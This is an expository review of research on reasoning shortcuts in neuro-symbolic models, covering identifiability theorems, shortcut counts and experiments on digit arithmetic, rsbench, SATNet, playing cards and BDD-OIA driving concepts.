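Bortolotti and colleagues extend the counting formula for fixed rules by summing over pairs of α and β, then subtracting the pairs with the intended semantics. The odd-sum task with only the digits 0 to 3 is small enough to count by hand. Suppose the training data contain all 16 pairs of digits and one network reads both images. The network can't give an even and an odd digit the same output, because replacing one with the other changes the label. An f that uses k different outputs determines k² of the 16 entries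 in the truth table and leaves the rest free.

| Outputs that f uses | Possible extractors | Free entries in β | Pairs of f and β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 × 2¹² = 49,152 |
| 3 | 48 | 7 | 48 × 2⁷ = 6,144 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 | 24 |

The total is 55,320. The published count appears to include versions in which the two images trade places, which doubles it to 110,640. Of these, 48 have the intended semantics and 110,592 are joint shortcuts. The software of Bortolotti and colleagues arrived at an estimate of about 111,000, against 63 shortcuts when the rule is fixed. (The paper describes this case as the digits 0 to 4, but its numbers fit four digits, not five.)

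Most of these joint shortcuts differ only in table entries that the model never uses, and removing the duplicates leaves 120. This correction matters more for larger tasks. With eight digits, the software estimated 5 × 10²⁰ joint shortcuts, but only about 4.2 million of them differ from one another on the outputs that f produces. A fixed rule allows about 262,000. The raw estimate therefore implies that learning the rule multiplies the ambiguity by more than a quadrillion, when the real factor is about 16.

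### When the labels determine both parts

The identifiability theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues makes the same assumptions about images, concepts and labels as the fixed-rule proofs, plus extremality. Under these assumptions, if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that reaches the maximum likelihood has the intended semantics. The theorem doesn't give a quick way to check whether a task meets this condition. Takemura and colleagues study how much computation such checks require, and present their work as a complement to the theorem.

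Adding two digits qualifies if the training data contain all 100 pairs and f processes each image separately. If f gave two different digits d and d′ the same output, β would receive the same input for the pairs (d, e) and (d′, e), although their sums differ. So f must give all ten digits different outputs. The data then determine all 100 entries of the truth table, but not which output f assigns to each digit.

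The odd-sum task fails because β can predict every label without distinguishing 2 from 4. If β can be any truth table, a task also fails when any combination of concepts is missing from training, because the labels don't determine that combination's entry. The real driving dataset would need about two million combinations. Real models have to rely on a restricted form of β, such as a linear layer, to fill in the missing entries correctly.

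### What models learned in the experiments

Bortolotti and colleagues trained six kinds of model on labels alone, with five random seeds each. DeepProbLog was given the correct rule. The other five had to learn their rules: a concept bottleneck model; Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns a truth table and uses fuzzy logic; a version of Deep Symbolic Learning with probabilistic logic; an ensemble of extractors that share one learned rule; and a *self-explaining neural network*, whose rule can change from image to image and which must also reconstruct the input.

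For the digit tasks, the researchers used 42,000 training examples covering all 100 pairs. Before scoring the concepts, they matched each output to the digit it correlated with best, so that renaming the digits would not lower the score. They scored the rule by feeding it the true digits under the same matching. All scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect model. *Concept collapse* is the share of the available concept values that the model never outputs.

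| Model | Sum: labels | Sum: concepts | Sum: rule | Odd sum: labels | Odd sum: concepts | Odd sum: rule | Odd sum: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, correct rule | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | – | 0.36 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Same, probabilistic logic | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
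| Ensemble | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

Most models recovered both the digits and addition on digit sums, where the theorem applies. On odd sums, they predicted the labels about as well but got most digits wrong.

The parity shortcut would produce the average F1 of 0.07 and the collapse of 0.80. A model that uses two of ten outputs has a collapse of 0.8. After matching, one output might stand for 4 but appear for all five even digits, which gives it a precision of 1/5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 1/3. The other output scores the same for an odd digit, and the remaining eight digits score zero, so the average is 0.067. A model with two outputs also trains only four of the 100 table entries, so a test on all 100 mostly measures untrained entries. A rule that scores near 0.5 on this test can therefore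 still be good for the two symbols the model uses.

The self-explaining network used nearly all its outputs and still scored only 0.49 on the concepts, so avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee correct concepts.

The bottleneck model's digit-sum results in the table also depended on a small extra loss term that rewards spreading predictions over many concept values. Without it, the label score remained 0.98, but the concept score fell to 0.74 and the rule score to 0.37. The theorem covers only models that fit the labels perfectly and satisfy extremality, and a model with a label score of 0.98 can evidently still get many digits wrong.

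The pattern was the same for rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, which the models had to sort into three classes by rules about shape, size, colour and material. Label scores were 0.99, concept scores were between 0.19 and 0.25, and scores for learned rules were about 0.01. On real dashcam images, the bottleneck model scored 0.62 for labels, 0.43 for concepts and 0.42 for the rule. The dashcam results are harder to interpret, because a model that gets so many labels wrong may just not have finished learning the task.

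### Correct concepts without the correct rule

Bortolotti and colleagues trained the bottleneck model without any even–odd pairs, then tested it only on those pairs. They varied two kinds of extra supervision. Concept annotations give f the true digits, and rule examples give β the true digits and the correct label.

| Concept annotations | Rule examples | Labels, trained pairs | Labels, missing pairs | Rule, trained pairs | Rule, missing pairs |
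|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| none | all | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| all | none | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| all | all | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Without extra supervision, the model got almost every missing pair wrong. If training had filled the free entries at random, some would have been right, so training seems to be biased toward a simple rule that happens to be wrong for those pairs.

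Full concept annotations teach f to read the digits, but they don't supply the missing entries of β. The rule score was 0.88 on the trained pairs and 0.31 on the missing ones. Someone who checked only the concepts would find nothing wrong with this model, but it would fail on most even–odd pairs.

Rule examples without concept annotations didn't help either. This is more surprising, because the true rule gives the right answer for the missing pairs even when f merges the digits, as the fixed-rule column of the earlier table shows. The model must therefore have applied its rule differently to f's outputs than to the true digits it learned the rule on, perhaps because those outputs were uncertain mixtures of digits. The label score on missing pairs rose to 0.97 only with both kinds of supervision, and even then the rule score varied widely between runs.

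The team also tried three methods that need no annotations, on the odd-sum task with all pairs present: the entropy term that spreads predictions over many values, a reconstruction penalty, and *contrastive learning*, which trains the model to treat altered copies of an image alike. None of them, alone or combined, improved the concepts or the rule. Contrastive learning did reduce collapse, but grouping the images by digit still fit the labels no better than other groupings that respect parity.

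### Why images alone cannot separate the factors

Researchers in representation learning study the same ambiguity for continuous properties of an image, such as an object's brightness and size, which they call *factors*. They usually start from a theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello and colleagues, 2019). Suppose two or more independent factors with a probability density generate the images. Then infinitely many invertible recodings of the factors leave their joint distribution unchanged, even though every new factor depends on every old one.

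Two factors are enough to see why. Let brightness z₁ and size z₂ be independent and follow the standard bell curve. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The new factors u and v are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. A generator that first turns u and v back into brightness and size produces the same images with the same frequencies, so no number of images could show which pair is the real one. For independent factors with other distributions, one can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate, and then undo the stretching.

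Yes-or-no concepts have the same problem. If pedestrians and red lights each appear in half of the scenes, independently of each other, then "a pedestrian appears" and "exactly one of the two appears" are also independent and each true in half of the scenes.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every dataset and every generator, but not one that relies on extra assumptions. Much of the later research looks for assumptions weak enough to be realistic, and labels are one source of them.

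### Many tasks that each use few factors

Labels from a single task may not help. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) considers models that apply a linear layer W to the learned factors z. If an invertible matrix L mixes the factors, the layer WL⁻¹ gives the same predictions, because WL⁻¹(Lz) = Wz, so maximum likelihood can't favour the unmixed version. This is the recoding argument from the start of the section, applied to continuous factors.

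They solve this by training on many tasks that each depend on only a few factors. Suppose one task has the label 3z₁ and another has −2z₂. Each label depends on only one true factor but on both rotated factors, because the rotation turns the labels into 3(u − v)/√2 and −2(u + v)/√2. Requiring the model to use as few factors as possible for each task therefore rules out the rotation.

Lachapelle and colleagues prove this in general for infinitely many tasks, a continuous extractor and linear layers that may use no more factors than the true ones do. They need five assumptions:

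- The distribution of the label determines the values that the linear layer outputs.
- The true factors vary in every direction, so that none is always a combination of the others.
- The tasks together depend on the factors in every direction.
- Tasks that use the same factors weight them in varied ways. If every task with brightness and size used only their sum, one learned factor for the sum would be enough.
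- For each factor, the tasks that don't use it together use all the others. With three factors, tasks on the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 3) are enough, so no task has to isolate a single factor.

Under these assumptions, each learned factor equals one true factor times a nonzero constant. Only the factors' order and scale, including sign, remain undetermined. The factors don't have to be independent, which is useful because real properties are often correlated.

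The strict limit on the number of factors makes the optimisation intractable, so Lachapelle and colleagues replaced it with a penalty on the size of the weights in each task's linear layer, which pushes the weights of unneeded factors to zero. They tested this method on 3D Shapes, a set of rendered objects, with labels that were noisy weighted sums of a few factors. With a suitable penalty, the learned factors correlated strongly with the true ones, even when the true factors correlated with each other. A method that assumes independent factors did much worse when the correlation was strong. But choosing the penalty is difficult because models that mix the factors can predict held-out labels just as well. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues (2025) have since proved a related result for a variant of the bottleneck model, also using labels and a sparsity penalty.

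### What ordinary classification can recover

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that a single classification task can recover the factors behind the images without requiring sparsity, though only up to a linear map. They assume that each image is generated from a vector z of d factors, scaled to length 1. Each class c has a centre v_c, also of length 1, and the vectors z of that class cluster around it with density proportional to exp(κ⟨v_c, z⟩), where the brackets denote the inner product and a larger κ means a tighter cluster. They also assume that all classes are equally common, that the image changes continuously with z, and that different values of z always give different images. The differences between the class centres must span all d dimensions, which takes at least d + 1 classes.

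The classifier consists of a continuous encoder f with d outputs and a linear layer with a weight vector w_c for each class. If it reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss, it predicts the true probability of every class. Comparing the log-probabilities of two classes i and k then gives

⟨w_i − w_k, f(x)⟩ = κ⟨v_i − v_k, z⟩.

Each pair of classes gives one such linear equation. Because the differences between the centres span all d dimensions, the equations together imply that f(x) = Az for some invertible matrix A.

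In simulations with five factors, 100 classes and κ = 10, a linear function of the encoder's outputs explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors. The share fell to 82.1% with 20 factors. It was 99.6% when the factors followed a normal distribution instead of the assumed one, and 85.4% when they followed a Laplace distribution.

The matrix A can be a rotation that mixes several concepts in each output. Take one image with brightness 0.6 and size 0.8, and another with brightness 0.8 and size 0.6. After a 45-degree rotation, the first output is (0.6 + 0.8)/√2 = 0.99 for both, so reading it as brightness would wrongly suggest that the images are equally bright. The second output is 0.14 for one image and −0.14 for the other, so brightness can still be recovered by combining the two outputs correctly. If the linear layer's weight vectors are rotated in the same way, every inner product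 stays the same, and so does every class probability, which means the labels can't correct the rotation.

### Whether this conflicts with the shortcut theorems

One theorem seems to imply that classification recovers the factors, while the others show that a model can predict every label correctly and still learn the wrong concepts. The results differ because the theorems make different assumptions about the labels.

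In the driving example, the scene determines the label with certainty, but three different scenes lead to "stop", so the labels don't distinguish them. In the setting of Reizinger and colleagues, the factors leave the label uncertain. An image halfway between two class centres could belong to either class. Moving z in any direction along the sphere changes the odds between some classes, and two different values of z never have the same class probabilities. This corresponds to the one-to-one rules of the previous section, for which the shortcut proofs also guarantee correct concepts.

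The theorems are therefore consistent. Labels can separate two sets of concept values only if the label probabilities differ between them. The driving task violates the assumptions of Reizinger and colleagues in two ways, because its labels are certain and its two classes give only one equation for two concepts.

In their simulations, tightening the classes to κ = 50 reduced the share of variance explained from 99.8% to 65.5%. The theorem still holds at this κ with unlimited data, and Reizinger and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because the samples crowd too closely around the class centres. Tighter classes also make most labels nearly certain, which brings the task closer to the setting of the shortcut theorems.

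Networks can retain more information than they need to predict their labels. When Reizinger and colleagues trained networks to recognise the category of rendered objects in 3D Shapes, a linear readout of the internal activity predicted the objects' size with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 from the raw pixels. But they needed the true sizes to fit that readout, whereas the shortcut theorems concern the named outputs of a model trained without such annotations.

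### One account of what remains ambiguous

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) offers a way to compare these guarantees. Its immediate focus is *sparse autoencoders*, which represent a network's internal activity with a small number of active features. The same autoencoder can learn very different features when trained from different random weights, and it is unclear which set, if any, is correct.

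A possible explanation of the data is a pair (Q, K), where Q is the distribution of the concepts and K is the process that turns concepts into observations. Two explanations can produce identical data but differ on which concepts lie behind a given observation. Squires and Ravikumar prove that, for a broad class of processes K, any two explanations that produce identical data are related by a translation between their concepts. If the processes are continuous and the concept distributions cover the whole concept space, this translation is an invertible recoding. One can then find what the data leave undetermined by looking for recodings that pass two tests: the recoded concepts must still have an allowed distribution, and the recoded process must still be allowed.

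With only images, a rotation of independent bell-curve factors passes both tests, because the new factors have the same distribution and the generator can be any function. Extra assumptions help by making one of the tests stricter. The framework is for unsupervised learning, but labels fit into it if we treat them as part of the observations and the inference layer as part of the process.

| Result | Main restriction | What remains open |
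|---|---|---|
| Locatello and colleagues | independent factors, any generator | infinitely many recodings that mix all the factors |
| Reizinger and colleagues | classes scattered around enough centres, linear classifier | any invertible linear map |
| Lachapelle and colleagues | many linear tasks that each use few factors | order and scale of the factors |
| Bortolotti and colleagues | no deterministic joint shortcuts, extremality | order of the concepts and coding of each one |
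| Fixed-rule proofs | no deterministic shortcuts, extremality | nothing |

The merged driving model gives different scenes the same code, so it isn't an invertible recoding. The counts of reasoning shortcuts include such mergers, which were the most common failure in the digit experiments.

The number of annotations needed to name the concepts afterwards also depends on what ambiguity remains. If a model reads both digits with one network and has learned to add them under its own coding, it needs no annotations, because entering the same output twice into its rule gives twice the digit that the output stands for. If the factors are known only up to a linear map, recovering brightness from d outputs takes at least d images with known brightness, and more if the measurements are noisy.

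## Controlled experiments with digits, bits and simple shapes

The proofs show which wrong concepts could fit the labels, but not which ones a model will learn in training. Experiments on tasks with known concepts can show this.

### Complete data

In their 2023 paper on reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues first tried two tasks whose training data contained every combination of concepts. One was the parity of three bits. The network received the bits themselves, so it only had to pass them on unchanged. The other was the sum of two handwritten digits, with 42,000 training examples. For each of three methods, they trained models from different random seeds until 30 reached a likelihood of at least 0.95, then counted how many of these had learned a shortcut. The threshold matters because only models that fit the labels perfectly or nearly so can meet the definition of a shortcut.

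| Share of models with a shortcut | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, all bits processed together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity, each bit processed separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Digit sum, both digits processed together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Digit sum, each digit processed separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros agree with the proofs, because the separate versions applied the same map at every position and only the correct reading fits that constraint. The digit sums with joint processing show something the proofs couldn't, which is that training is biased toward the correct digits, though too weakly to rely on. About 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ readings preserve every sum, and only one is correct. Random selection would almost certainly never find it, but about one run in six with the semantic loss did.

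### Sixteen pairs of digits

Processing digits separately is no longer enough when the training data lack some combinations. Marconato and colleagues showed this with the task that keeps even and odd digits apart, in which the training data contain only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs. Two of the sums are 4 + 8 = 12 and 9 + 3 = 12, so a model can read 4 as 9 and 8 as 3 without changing the answer. A model that swaps 0 with 5, 2 with 7, 4 with 9, 6 with 1, and 8 with 3 gets every training sum right but misreads every digit.

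The researchers trained each method with ten seeds. With labels alone, the semantic loss reached an F1 of 99.3% on the labels and 0.2% on the digits. In this implementation, a small extra network computes the label from the extractor's raw outputs, so the labels can be right even when the named digits don't add up to them. Logic tensor networks have no such network but scored similarly, with 98.1% on the labels and 0.3% on the digits.

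Such low digit scores mean training didn't choose at random among the 35 shortcuts. Ten of the 35 get all the even digits or all the odd digits right, and a single run of that kind would have raised the average well above 0.3%. The confusion matrices for the runs with the best label scores show that DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks used only three digit values. Just two of the 36 consistent readings do this. In one of them, the model reads 0, 1, 5 and 6 as 3, it reads 2, 3, 7 and 8 as 5, and it reads 4 and 9 as 7. The sum 4 + 8 then becomes 7 + 5. Sorting images into three groups is simpler than telling ten digits apart, so this result is consistent with a bias towards simple solutions, although the experiment didn't test for one.

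Marconato and colleagues then added three remedies, alone and in combination: a reconstruction penalty, the entropy term that spreads predictions over all digit values, and concept supervision for the digits 4 and 9 only.

In theory, this supervision is enough, because the reading of 4 determines the readings of the other even digits, and the reading of 9 determines those of the other odd digits. If a model has to use all ten values, or give every digit a different value, it can read the digits in only two ways, the correct one and the complete exchange.

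The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Added to the labels | DeepProbLog: labels | Digits | Semantic loss: labels | Digits | Logic tensor networks: labels | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 | 0.1 | 99.4 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Supervision of 4 and 9 | 84.9 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
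| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 | 0.2 | 99.6 | 0.1 | 97.9 | 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and supervision | 84.0 | 1.9 | 99.3 | 61.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and supervision | 91.9 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 41.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

No single remedy worked. With supervision alone, the semantic loss learned the 4s and 9s but not the other digits, which explains its score of close to 20%. DeepProbLog misread even the two digits it had annotations for. With logic tensor networks, the annotations interfered with label training, so the researchers gave them a weight of only 0.01. They also chose all their settings first for the best label score, which can be very high even when a model uses a shortcut. The 0.2% in this row therefore reflects how they balanced the two objectives and doesn't contradict the argument that two annotated digits identify all ten.

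Entropy and supervision together worked well for two of the three methods, probably because the entropy term penalizes the three-value reading and the annotations then separate the correct reading from the complete exchange. The third method, the semantic loss, never exceeded 61.5% on the digits, probably because its label network gives it extra freedom. In theory, reconstruction should serve the same purpose as the entropy term, but its effect depended on the method. Combined with supervision, it raised the semantic loss's digit score from 21.5% to 61.5%, while the other two methods stayed below 2%. Marconato and colleagues note that reconstruction interfered with label training in DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks.

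Researchers still use this task, for instance to study prototype methods in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026).

### Sums and products

The same 2023 paper tested whether a second label helps. The training data contained only the digit pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), and the models learned to predict the sum, the product or both. The results are again F1 scores in percent.

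| Training labels | DeepProbLog: labels | Digits | Semantic loss: labels | Digits | Logic tensor networks: labels | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 68.1 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| Product | 100.0 | 37.6 | 100.0 | 76.1 | 98.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

Only one incorrect reading fits the three sums, and it treats both 0 and 2 as 1. If training favored neither reading, about half of the 30 runs would have found the correct digits, but none did. As in the even–odd task, the wrong reading uses fewer values, three instead of four. DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks also had trouble with the digit 3, so they didn't learn even the shortcut perfectly, which lowered their label scores.

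With products alone, the digit 2 appears only next to a 0, and the product is 0 whatever the model takes the 2 to be. In their best runs, the semantic loss and logic tensor networks never recognised a 2 but read the other three digits correctly, so they scored about 75%. DeepProbLog recognised only the 0. Its errors would fit swapping 1 and 3, which leaves their product unchanged.

Predicting both labels solved the problem for all three methods, without any concept annotations. A second label of this kind is easy to obtain for arithmetic tasks, but engineers working with street scenes would first have to find another decision that depends on the same concepts in a different way.

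### Hidden digit labels in SATNet

Concept labels can also enter training without anyone noticing. SATNet is a neural network layer that learns logical rules from examples. In 2019 its developers reported that it solved 63.2% of test Sudoku puzzles from pictures of the digits, apparently without labels identifying the digit in each picture. Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found in the published code that the training procedure did supply these labels.

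The model receives 81 pictures, one per cell, and outputs the completed grid. Only the cells that start out empty should count towards the loss, but the code also compared the given cells with their true digits. This has no effect on puzzles made of symbols, because the layer copies the given cells to the output unchanged. In puzzles made of pictures, it turns every given cell into a labelled training image. With about 36 given cells per puzzle and 9,000 training puzzles, the model had more than 300,000 digit labels.

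Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss and trained the model with ten seeds. It solved no puzzles, not even in the training set, and its digit classifier never did better than chance. On puzzles made of symbols, the change made no difference. Even with the leaked labels, eight of the ten seeds failed completely. In the two successful runs, the network first learned to classify digits from the leaked labels and only then began to solve puzzles.

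The 2025 version of the overview by Marconato and colleagues cites this work among examples of reasoning shortcuts, but uses the term loosely, because the corrected SATNet got the labels wrong as well as the concepts. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, showed that the failure wasn't inherent in the task. They reached full accuracy without leaked labels by adding a pre-training stage that needs no annotations. SATNet is better evidence that a model's success with "labels only" means little until someone has checked what the loss function contains.

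### The rsbench suite

By 2024, tasks with known shortcuts were scattered across the literature. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, brought together eight tasks in a suite called rsbench. Three use arithmetic on handwritten digits, including the even–odd task and a new one with systems of equations. Another new task applies random logical formulas to handwritten bits. Two more use shapes. In one, the model decides whether images of coloured squares, triangles and circles follow the same pattern. In the other, it decides whether a rendered scene contains two objects with the same shape and colour. The last two tasks use driving scenes, one with real photographs and one with computer-generated images. Every task except the one with real photographs has a generator, so researchers can choose which combinations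 of concepts appear in training and which only in testing.

The suite also includes software that counts shortcuts before any training. For the parity of three bits with complete data, Bortolotti and colleagues report 24, including the correct reading. The earlier count for a separate network per bit was four, but the software also counts readings in which the outputs swap positions. Three bits have six possible orders, and each order allows four ways to flip an even number of bits. For "all three bits are 1", the count is six, one for each order. With a single training example, the count rises to 192 for parity. For the other rule, it rises to 48 if the example is positive and 336 if it is negative.

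Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of model on three of the tasks, with ten seeds each. DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks received the rules. A concept bottleneck model had to learn its rule but received a few concept annotations, covering 100 examples in the digit task, 20 in the pattern task and about 700 in the synthetic driving task. The other two were an ordinary neural network and a model built on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. Neither has named concepts, so the researchers estimated concepts from their internal activity. The last column gives label scores when the ambulance's emergency rule replaces the ordinary one.

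| Model (F1 scores) | Even–odd: labels | Concepts | Patterns: labels | Concepts | Driving: labels | Concepts | Ambulance: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic tensor networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
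| CLIP-based model | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

No model scored above 0.61 on concepts in any task. All of them did worse under the ambulance rule, but the size of the drop didn't follow the concept scores. In the driving task, the ordinary network and the CLIP-based model had almost the same concept score, yet one's label score fell by 0.46 and the other's by 0.09. Both models' concept estimates are noisy, so these models are harder to compare with the rest.

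In the even–odd task, logic tensor networks had a concept collapse of 0.70, meaning they used three of the ten digit values, as in the 2023 confusion matrices. But their label score was 0.66, compared with 98.1% in the 2023 experiments. Implementation and tuning evidently affect results a great deal, even when the method and task are nominally the same.

Bortolotti and colleagues chose these tasks because they permit shortcuts, so the results can't show how common shortcuts are elsewhere. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their overview that it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications. Takemura and colleagues later analysed eight domains from the suite and found that forbidding two symbols from sharing a meaning removed all shortcuts in only two of them. Adding constraints resolved seven of the eight when the better of two methods was used for each domain.

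### Playing cards with equal values

NeurASP trains a neural network through rules written in a logic programming language. Rader and Russo (2026) mainly wanted to make this training faster. In *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching*, they tested an improved version on photographs of playing cards. Each example contained two, three or four cards and was labelled only with the sum of their values. The model had to learn to recognise all 52 cards from these labels.

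They assigned card values in two ways. In the first, each suit adds a different amount to the card's rank (0, 13, 26 or 39), so every card has its own value. In the second, each suit multiplies the rank by 1, 2, 3 or 4, so some cards have equal values. For example, the 3 of clubs and the 2 of spades are both worth 6. The table gives average accuracies over five runs. Its last column shows the expected label accuracy if every misread card led to a wrong total.

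| Values | Cards shown | Card accuracy | Label accuracy | Expected label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 2 | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| All different | 3 | 94% | 83% | 83% |
| All different | 4 | 86% | 60% | 55% |
| Some equal | 2 | 67% | 98% | 45% |
| Some equal | 3 | 66% | 90% | 29% |
| Some equal | 4 | 58% | 74% | 11% |

When all values differ, the measured label accuracy is close to the expected accuracy, so the misread cards are ordinary errors that make the total wrong. When some values are equal, most misread cards don't change the total. Both cases use the same photographs and the same kind of network, so the difference must come from the rule.

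The 67% is close to what chance would produce. Under multiplication, the 52 cards have only 34 different values. A network that learned every value correctly and picked at random among the cards sharing that value would get one card right per value on average, or 34 of 52 (65%).

In the two-card version with equal values, label accuracy converged to the same level in all five runs, but card accuracy settled at very different levels. According to Rader and Russo, each run assigned the equal-valued cards differently and merged a different number of them. Someone who trained only one model might therefore get much better or worse concepts than average and be unable to tell from the label accuracy.

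### Which solution training reaches

Two studies from 2026 looked more closely at the training process. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) used random digit pairs, without deliberately leaving out any combinations, and one network for both positions. Ten models learned sums and ten learned products. Xu then looked for test pairs in which a model misread a digit but still predicted the correct label. The sum models produced none in 20,000 evaluations. The product models produced 94, all with a product of 0.

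The loss function explains why these errors occur at 0. If the model is certain that one digit is a 0, it already gives the correct product a probability of 1, so the loss provides no signal about the other digit. Xu checked this by redefining the operation so that 7 took over the role of 0. After retraining, all 33 errors of this kind occurred at 7.

These errors are isolated misreadings, not a systematic remapping. The product models read both digits correctly in about 97% of pairs, because nearly every digit also appears with nonzero partners, from which the network can learn it. From how often the models confused each digit, Xu calculated that ordinary mistakes would produce 6.2 such errors per model, and the actual number was 9.4. Most of the errors are therefore ordinary mistakes that multiplication by zero hides. Xu's experiment contrasts with the more ambiguous tasks because it shows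 that a rule can permit many wrong readings of a single example without causing the network to learn a wrong meaning for any digit.

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, asked why training settles on one solution when many fit. They used groups of four small photographs of birds and cats, each group labelled with its number of cats. In their first experiment, they used six groups with one, two or three cats each, and there were 9,216 ways to name the 24 animals as birds or cats that matched the counts. From each starting point, they trained four models with updates that differed only in the directions in which learning was fast or slow. All 96 models fitted every count, but the four from the same starting point always ended with four different sets of names. Only three of the 96 named every training image correctly.

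Gao and Jiang also proved that an early choice can become permanent. Let E be the probability that the model's current names satisfy all the counts. To change an animal's name from "bird" to "cat", the model must pass through a point where it gives the two names equal probability for that image. If the other names stay fixed, only one of the two can give the correct count, so E is at most 1/2 at that point. Training with small enough steps never lowers E, so once E exceeds 1/2, the model can no longer change any name, right or wrong. In the experiment, they altered the updates in three different ways for each of the 96 models when E passed 1/2, and no names changed afterwards. The proof assumes fixed image features and updates that use all the training data at once, so it doesn't directly cover ordinary training of a whole network.

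For that case, they trained complete networks on 1,024 images with the standard optimisers SGD and Adam. Adam fitted all the counts from all 32 starting points, and SGD did so from 28. At each of the 28 starting points where both succeeded, the two optimisers chose different names, with a median of 90 disagreements. Models trained on the true names recognised new photographs better than every model trained on counts, and the gap grew by about one percentage point for each additional percent of training images that were misnamed.

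Gao and Jiang also tested a task in which only the correct names fit, again with fixed image features. The groups were pairs, some with two animals of the same kind and some with one of each. A count of zero or two cats reveals both names. A mixed pair fits either order, so if the model has both names reversed, training on it reinforces the mistake. When mixed pairs made up 90% of the loss, all 96 runs recovered every name. At 98%, 25 of the 96 runs got stuck with every name reversed, at a local optimum where the same-kind pairs could not outweigh the mixed ones. These models gave the wrong count for every same-kind pair, so the failure could be detected from the labels.

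## Tests on driving scenes and bird photographs

Because human annotators supply the "true" concepts for photographs, a low concept score may reflect a bad model or a bad annotation.

### Four actions and 21 reasons

The main test on real driving scenes uses BDD-OIA, a dataset built from 22,924 five-second dashcam clips of busy streets (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020, *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*). Online workers marked which of four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) were possible and chose reasons from a list of 21, such as "traffic light is green". Other researchers now treat these reasons as the ground-truth concepts.

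The workers labeled reasons, not every object in the picture. The training images contain eight pedestrians each on average, but the workers chose "obstacle: person" only 163 times in the whole dataset. They seem to have reserved it for people who forced the car to stop. A network that detected every pedestrian would therefore score badly on this concept.

In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues wrote safety rules that connect the 21 concepts to the four actions. The car can't stop and move forward at once, and the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle. A left turn requires at least one of three permitting concepts (a left-turn lane, a green light for turning, or a car ahead that is turning left) and none of three forbidding ones (no lane on the left, an obstacle there, or a solid line). They trained DeepProbLog with these rules on about 16,000 frames. Image features from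 an object detector already trained on other photographs and on driving scenes gave the extractor an advantage. The table gives average F1 scores in percent over ten runs.

| Training | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Labels and entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Labels and concept annotations | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Labels, annotations and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept annotations only, then the rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |
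| Bottleneck model with annotations and extra unnamed concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

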